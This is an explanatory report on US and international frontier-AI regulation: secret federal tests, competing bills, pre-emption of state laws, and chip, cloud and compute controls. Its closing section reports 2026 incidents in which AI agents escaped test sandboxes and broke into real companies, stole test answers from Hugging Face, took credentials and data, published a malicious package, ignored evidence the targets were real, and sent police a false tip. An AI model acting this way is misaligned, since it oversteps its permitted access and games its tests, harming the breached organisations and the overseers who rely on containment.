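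The administration has a reasonable argument for keeping some of the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact hacking problems could train its model to do badly on them. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which models qualify, who decides, or what happens when a model does badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as a federal standard, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

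On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the freedom of information law, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

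The testing centre has become less open and possibly less independent. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its reviews while they put Trump's order into effect. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president may want a product to pass a test because it is popular, or to fail because he dislikes its maker, and scientists who report to his staff may find it harder to give him a result he doesn't want.

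On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Commerce Department is changing its communications to match. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A federal official who mentions super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot, so Congress would have to define the term carefully in any law banning superintelligence.

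### The bills, compared by power

The main federal proposals other than the Sanders–Casar bill would regulate advanced AI without banning superintelligence outright. They differ mostly in what an official could do about a dangerous model:

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy | Senate bill from 2025, not passed |
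| Great American AI Act | Audits of developers | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to shut down AI systems | Proposal, not law |
| Senate draft reported in September | Duty of care, and a power to block releases | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Corrective orders, under Lori Trahan's November revisions | House proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority | Outline |
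| Dario Amodei's plan | Outside testing, a power to block risky training, and a waiting period | Company proposal from November |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

#### Tests and audits

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over material such as code and weights on request. The department is a sensible choice for weapons-related testing because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and its staff are used to handling secrets.

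A company that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour, so it could afford the minimum fine for a long time. But it would also be breaking a direct prohibition on deployment, which is harder to explain to customers and shareholders.

The bill makes participation compulsory but sets no minimum score for models. A developer could cooperate fully and still release a model that did badly on a test of whether it would help someone make nerve agents. Congress would learn of the danger and could use the results to write a stricter law. That makes the bill more useful than a secret voluntary review, but officials would still need a separate power to act on a bad result.

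The Great American AI Act relies on audits, as Illinois does. A federal requirement could give the new profession of AI auditors enough work to develop common standards. But audits are slow, and an auditor visiting Anthropic in spring 2026 might have approved its procedures for testing safeguards when Amazon's researchers could still have found a way past the safeguards in June.

#### Duties and orders

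Under a *duty of care*, a company has to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The duty is flexible, so a company can't excuse a reckless release by pointing out that no rule mentioned the danger. But the usual remedy is compensation, which is of limited use after a pandemic. The Senate draft from September would combine the duty with a power to block releases. This combination comes close to the prohibition that New York dropped from the RAISE Act, and is open to the same objection that it is too vague. Published thresholds for particular dangers would answer much of that objection.

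A corrective order is less drastic because the regulator tells a company to fix a specific problem, and the product can stay on sale. This would have suited the Fable 5 case well. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to block Amazon's technique, and perhaps to restrict hacking-related requests until the new classifier was ready, while users continued to write emails and translate documents. Trahan, a Democratic representative and co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. Nolan quotes her as arguing that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

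A corrective order works only if someone knows how to correct the problem. A company can train a classifier in two weeks, but it may not know why its agents ignore their instructions, as some did in the break-ins of 2026. In that case, the regulator needs a way to stop the system while people look for the cause.

The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at that situation. Shutting down a closed model is technically easy, as Anthropic showed in June, but a shutdown doesn't affect copies of published weights on other people's computers. It also harms people who depend on the model. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick noted that businesses and public agencies use these systems to find and repair security flaws, so a shutdown meant to stop hackers could also take a tool away from the hackers' targets. European lawmakers reacted to the June order by calling it an American "kill switch" and arguing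 for AI of their own. A formal power to shut systems down would strengthen that argument.

The emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act outline could let the government act as quickly as it did with the June order, without pretending that a chatbot's answer is an export. Any such power is easy to abuse, and the House members' questions to Lutnick suggest good limits for it. They asked what evidence officials had, whether officials had applied the same standard to other models, who could restore access, and by which criteria. A statute could require answers to these questions within days of an order, and could make the order expire unless a court or agency renewed it.

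#### Amodei's outline

Amodei's plan, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would apply earlier in a model's development than a rule about releases. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

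Of the seven proposals, these measures are closest to the concerns behind a ban, because they deal with training and internal use, where a superintelligence would first appear. The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement modestly. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei opposes a general pause, so a developer that passed each assessment and waited long enough could build a superintelligence.

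His company would also have to follow these rules, which makes the plan more credible, but the rules might also give it an advantage over smaller competitors. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily host resident evaluators, while a start-up with 30 employees would find the cost harder to bear. Smaller and open-source developers already worry that the White House framework will push customers towards government-approved closed models. A high threshold for the size of training runs would protect most of them, and a start-up that can pay for one of the largest training runs in the world can probably also afford an evaluator.

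The proposals would work better in combination. An agency that could shut down models but had no tests of its own would be in much the same position as the Commerce Department in June, which acted on someone else's report and could not show that the danger was unusual. Even excellent tests would not let an agency stop a release if it had no power to issue orders.

### Should federal law replace state law?

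Federal law can displace state law, which is called *pre-emption*. Congress can pre-empt state rules by passing a statute that expressly overrides them, or one that people can't obey without breaking them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but can tell federal agencies to challenge it.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, to attach conditions to certain federal funds, and to draft recommendations for Congress, according to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI Plan at Hill Hearing, Withholds National Framework Details*. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's SB 53 remains in force, and New York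 and Illinois are preparing to enforce their laws in January.

The threat to funding may deter states more than the lawsuits do. A state confident of winning in court may still hesitate to pass an AI law if it could lose federal money while the case continues.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have gone further by freezing certain state AI laws for three years. If Congress had passed it on 1 March 2027 and the freeze had covered the Illinois law, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement, due to begin in January 2028, until March 2030. Three years is a long time in AI, given how much the technology changed between 2023 and 2026. A temporary freeze could also become permanent if companies persuaded Congress to renew it.

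Plans put forward in November would make federal law a minimum and keep stronger state laws. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A state could also require developers to report stolen weights even if Congress did not.

#### The case for one national rule

The strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, and voters in Texas have no say in who governs California. Fifty different laws would also be expensive to follow, especially for smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers. And some of the tests need classified weapons information, which state officials don't have.

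The argument about classified tests is the most convincing. California can't realistically assess whether a model would help design a nuclear weapon, and it would be wasteful for several states to try. This is a good reason for the federal government to run the tests, but it doesn't justify stopping states from requiring incident reports or protecting whistleblowers.

The complaint about conflicting laws is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws on these models are so similar. Conflicting laws are more of a problem in areas such as employment and discrimination, where states have taken different approaches. Congress could simplify the rules in those areas without changing the laws on catastrophic risk.

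#### The case for keeping the state laws

The states have the only American laws written specifically to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A freeze on these laws without equally strong federal duties would replace legal obligations with a voluntary framework that the public can't read. The state laws are weak, but California's Attorney General can at least sue a company that breaks its own framework.

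States can also try out ideas with less political risk. Illinois will find out whether annual audits are worth the money, and New York will find out whether a regulator funded by the companies can attract good staff. Congress would learn more by watching these experiments for a few years than by stopping them.

A drawback of a federal minimum is that companies would still have to follow up to 51 sets of rules. Congress could reduce this burden by letting companies file one report for all authorities, which would have to meet the shortest deadline and use the broadest definition of an incident. It could also pre-empt state law only on subjects where federal law imposes a real duty. If a federal agency tested every frontier model for help with biological weapons, a state would lose little by giving up its own test. But if Congress required nothing about stolen weights, the states should remain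 free to act.

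## Controls on chips, data centres and training compute

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the threshold that US states use, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cap training compute. These rules work only if an authority can find out how much compute a developer has used. It helps that training takes place on expensive chips that only a few companies make, and that governments have started to control those chips directly.

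Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips are easier to control than algorithms. A government can detect a large cluster of chips, count the chips and deny people access to them, but it can do very little of this with an algorithm. The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

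### From chips to a training run

The rule of thumb from earlier, six operations for each weight and each token, connects the chips to the legal thresholds. In many large models only some of the weights take part in processing any one token, so the calculation uses these *active* weights. A model with 10^12 active weights reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after

10^26 / (6 × 10^12) = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

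or about 17 trillion.

Suppose the developer trains this model on Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of their peak. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip then performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations,

and the whole run takes

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) = 2.9 million chip-days.

A company with 30,000 of these chips would need a little over three months, while one with 1,000 would need almost eight years. Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer of them to finish in the same time.

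An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it ran them, can also calculate an upper limit on the computing it did. At full speed, 30,000 H100s can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations a day. If the company reports a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the inspector can check whether the dates and electricity bills fit that figure, without seeing the model or trusting the company's count.

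Six kinds of control use this connection, and each gives an authority different information:

| Control | What an authority can observe | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in law | The size of a training run, as the developer calculates it | In force in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow in January |
| Chip export controls | The buyer and destination at the time of sale | In force, and stricter since 19 November |
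| Location checks | Where a chip is after the sale | Nvidia has its own system; a bill would require tracking or inventory checks |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is renting the chips | Required in effect for some customers with Chinese owners |
| Data-centre reporting | Size, electricity use and location | Proposed in S. 4214 |
| On-chip mechanisms | Possibly what the chip is doing | Mostly research |

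### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the same office that ordered two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. The department still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

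Some buyers get around these controls. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named two other ways around them: intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips abroad (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

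It can also be hard to tell who the buyer is. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

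#### Three measures in the defence bill

Congress may soon tighten the controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). China's government objected that month to the plan to include three such measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Scott backed the chip bills for the first time on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Politico (cited in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). By then House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three, but Congress had not yet passed the final bill.

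The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. America's partners would have 150 days to align their export controls with America's, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

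The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run, because chip factories depend on machines that are harder to smuggle than servers. These machines are enormous and need regular maintenance from the company that built them.

All three measures control who gets American technology, but they do not limit what American developers can train. They could help enforce an international ban on superintelligence, because inspectors would have better records of where the chips went. They would not stop a criminal in the United States from using an existing model to write malware.

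### Finding a chip after the sale

Until recently, chipmakers mostly had to send people to check where their chips had gone, and such inspections can raise suspicions without settling them. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after inspecting its data centres. Mollman reports that Huang told senators Nvidia had got the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but that he also said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

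A location check can be done remotely. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be further away than

(0.005 × 200,000) / 2 = 500 kilometres.

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The check can therefore rule out China, though it isn't precise enough to distinguish between buildings in Singapore. It works only if nobody has extracted the secret key and put it in another device.

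Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. On 30 November it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track processors for government audits, according to Faisal. Smugglers will not run it voluntarily, but if a customer buys 5,000 chips and only 4,200 respond, the chipmaker knows which data centre to visit and can stop selling to that customer.

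Knowing a chip's location is useful for enforcing export controls but much less useful for enforcing most AI safety rules. The delay in a chip's replies can be used to estimate where it is, but the delay would be the same whether a chip in Virginia was training a prohibited model or recommending films.

### Knowing who rents the chips

Developers can train large models on rented chips. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, without any chips entering China. Scott told the hearing that the committee had seen reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

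A cloud company can prevent some of this by checking its customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it left office without adopting the rule. In November 2026 the Trump administration introduced a narrower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping people from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

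The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.

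"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as roughly 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, about 13 months to reach 10^25, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train a useful model, but not one of the largest.

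Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split up a large training run. Copies of a finished model that work on separate tasks hardly need to communicate, so the rule doesn't stop a customer from renting 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and running copies in all of them.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already served Chinese-owned customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

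These checks could support safety rules as well as trade policy. A cloud company that must know the ultimate owner of a customer with 750 chips could also ask whether the customer is planning a training run above a legal threshold. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the November rule does not require the company to ask American customers this, so a regulator in California would learn nothing new about a local start-up.

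The bureau also used the rule to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that the Trump administration had never enforced. This removed the export category written for the weights of certain AI models, even though the department had treated access to two models as an export five months earlier. The department kept controls on the hardware.

### China's draft export controls

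China is also extending its export controls to AI. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The controls would apply to companies deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to companies letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

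The United States now controls remote use of its chips by Chinese-owned companies, whereas China would not restrict remote use of its models. China's approach makes some sense, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can still refuse a dangerous request or close an account.

The draft does less about open-source models, which are the hardest to control. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The ministry could in principle examine new models before their release, but the draft's supporters would have to show that a simplified licence still includes a serious test for dangerous abilities.

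Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Registration could give China's government a record of which companies transfer advanced AI abroad.

### Reporting on data centres, or stopping their construction

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, planning permission, cooling equipment and a big connection to the electricity grid. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made owners report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

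The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill, S. 4214, would bring back reporting, but its main purpose is to halt the building or upgrading of AI data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and it shares its aim with a campaign by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. In the U.S. Senate text, AI data centres include any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site that needs more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks.

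If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20 megawatts can power roughly 14,000 of them. At the same 40% of peak, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. The 20-megawatt threshold is therefore low enough to include data centres that matter for frontier models. The first part of the definition has no minimum size, so it could include much smaller ones.

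The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed a set of laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, and ensure that new data centres didn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to give local communities a veto. A legislator who cares only about biological weapons would have to wait for agreement on jobs and the environment before construction could resume.

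Existing data centres could keep operating. A company that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and then start another. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, and the ban on upgrades would stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones. But the bill would not limit the size of models or require anyone to test them until Congress passed the further laws it calls for.

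The bill's reporting rules are oddly incomplete for AI safety. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre, covering its finances, electricity, water, noise, emissions and wages, among other things. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips, the customers or the training runs. An analyst could estimate the number of chips from the electricity use, but not what the chips were used for. The secretary would have strong powers to check the reports, including subpoenas and inspections, so requiring these three items would make the reports much more useful.

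S. 4214 would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. Supporters could argue that the export ban would keep companies from moving abroad, while opponents could argue that it would push America's allies to buy chips from China. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

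### Controls built into the chip

Chips could enforce some rules themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed a small security module on the chip that the chip's owner can't easily alter. The module could, for example, check for a valid operating licence and slow the chip down if the licence had expired. More ambitious designs would keep a signed record of the chip's work, so an inspector could confirm that 30,000 chips had not spent three months on one unreported training run.

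This is the only one of the six controls that might show what a chip is being used for without an inspector in the building. It would be especially valuable for a treaty between countries that don't want each other's inspectors reading their code. But the owner has physical possession of the chip and years to attack it. A weakness in the security module could also let hackers disable hospitals' computers along with illegal data centres. The millions of chips already in use don't have these features and would remain useful for years.

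### How better methods wear away a threshold

A threshold can lose its value even if everybody obeys it. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. At exactly threefold, the requirement falls to a tenth after

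log(10) / log(3) = 2.1 years.

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore take 10^25 in a little over two years. The estimate is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

Suppose training a model to have a dangerous skill takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. If that requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could train a model with the same skill from January 2028 without crossing the threshold in the state laws, and from about February 2030 without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk. By the spring of 2032, the training run would fit under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, unless the treaty's technical body had lowered the cap.

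The same arithmetic weakens chip controls. During an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, a Chinese developer with a fixed stock of chips could improve its methods enough to make each chip worth

3^1.5 = 5.2

of the old ones. American developers would improve too, so the ban might preserve their lead. It would not keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach for long.

Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the largest gains came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger, above all the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. The paper concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed. If this pattern continues, a terrorist group with a few dozen chips will gain less from each new method than a company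 with 100,000.

Legislators can lower a threshold every year as dangerous skills come to require less compute, but chips also get cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. Even if the threshold stays at 10^26, a growing number of harmless models will cross it, while models below it gain dangerous skills. Dividing the threshold by three every year would cover many more harmless models. The regulator would then need either a larger staff or a quick way to exempt these models from most of the duties.

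### Abilities that the training count misses

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it do more work when somebody uses it. A model that spends an hour on a problem, tries several approaches and checks its answers can solve problems that defeat the same model in a minute. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active weight. Suppose someone runs 10,000 copies of the model with 10^12 active weights for a week, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second. The total is

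10,000 × 50 × (2 × 10^12) × 604,800 = 6 × 10^23 operations.

This is less than 1% of the compute that trained the model, and none of it counts towards a training threshold. Yet 10,000 tireless programmers could find a lot of software flaws in a week. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute would become less useful as developers used more of their compute to run models. Chip controls are less affected, because a chip counts towards the November rule's limit whether the customer is training a model or running one. The cap on a system's running speed that Anthony Aguirre has proposed would also be less affected.

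Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a cheaper way round a threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its large reasoning model R1, to train several small open-weight models. One of them, with only 7 billion weights, solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the developer went through them twice, the extra training took only

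6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) = 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do that in about 15 hours. Neither the draft treaty nor any other rule described here would restrict a run of this size. The small model had already gone through ordinary training, and this run taught it mathematics, but someone could use the same method with chemistry questions. The large model's developer is best placed to stop this, because it can notice an account that asks hundreds of thousands of similar questions. But if the large model is open-weight, as R1 was, people can run it without going through the developer, who then can't see their questions.

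Specialised models raise a different problem, because a small amount of compute goes a long way in a narrow field. Evo 2, a model that scientists released in 2025 to read and write DNA, has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual formula, this took

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

under a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. Later that year, researchers used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. A less careful team could make a different choice without crossing any threshold now in force.

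Biden's 2023 order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2. A legislature could bring it back fairly easily. The lower threshold would affect few ordinary companies, because most of them don't train models on DNA.

### How well compute predicts danger

Training compute predicts a model's ability well across a very wide range of compute. Nobody has trained a good general-purpose coding model with 10^20 FLOP, and the models that have caused the most concern since 2025 came from companies with enormous clusters. The relationship is much weaker among models that are already large, as Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 showed.

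Pretraining compute can also be a poor guide to dangerous skills. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) gave models difficult questions about practical laboratory work. The best model, o3, answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Someone who ranked OpenAI's models by pretraining compute alone would have put GPT-4.5 first and examined o3 later. The state laws also count reinforcement learning, which avoids this mistake, but regulators still can't tell from a compute total whether the extra training taught a model virology or poetry.

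A threshold also gives regulators only a short warning. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming chip typically matched the best models from less than a year earlier. A regulator that tested a large model's hacking ability in January might find similar ability in models running on home computers by December.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this evidence. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues defend a similar role for it in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Compute is currently the only measure that is known before training, is easy to check, and spares thousands of small companies from paying for tests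 they don't need.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies by features such as their spending on AI research, instead of regulating each model by its size. A company that spends billions on research would remain under supervision even if its next breakthrough needed only 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator could examine internal use as well as finished products. This would solve much of the problem with efficient methods and running time. The approach would miss a small laboratory that distils someone else's model, so it would work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

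The filter argument supports the EU and state laws better than it supports a ban that relies on compute. If a filter in one of these laws misses a dangerous model, officials can still designate it later, as the European Commission can, or respond when something goes wrong. Under a treaty with a compute cap, a similar mistake could let someone build superintelligence legally. That is a good reason to set the cap far below the level at which anyone expects superintelligence, even though a lower cap would also block many useful models.

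## How the rules applied to the AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened while a company was testing how well its models could hack. There are no known injuries, so the cases fell outside most of California's definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's definition is broader, but the first formal questions from EU officials became public only in October.

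| Event | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October |

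### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and the agents were supposed to stay off the internet. On 8 July some of them got online and worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems to get the answers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

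OpenAI had missed several warnings. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that agents in a training run had got onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

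Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July. On 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and it also told law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. In an update to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

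The company shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also isolated its tests more strictly, monitored agents' written reasoning more closely, and put one central team in charge of responding to incidents.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next. In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's machine and told Claude it had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner.

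Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It then used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

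The first search missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that claim on 9 September, after its researchers found that the models had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company has since tightened its test environments, set stricter requirements for testing partners and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

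In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Meta, Google and the false murder tip

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

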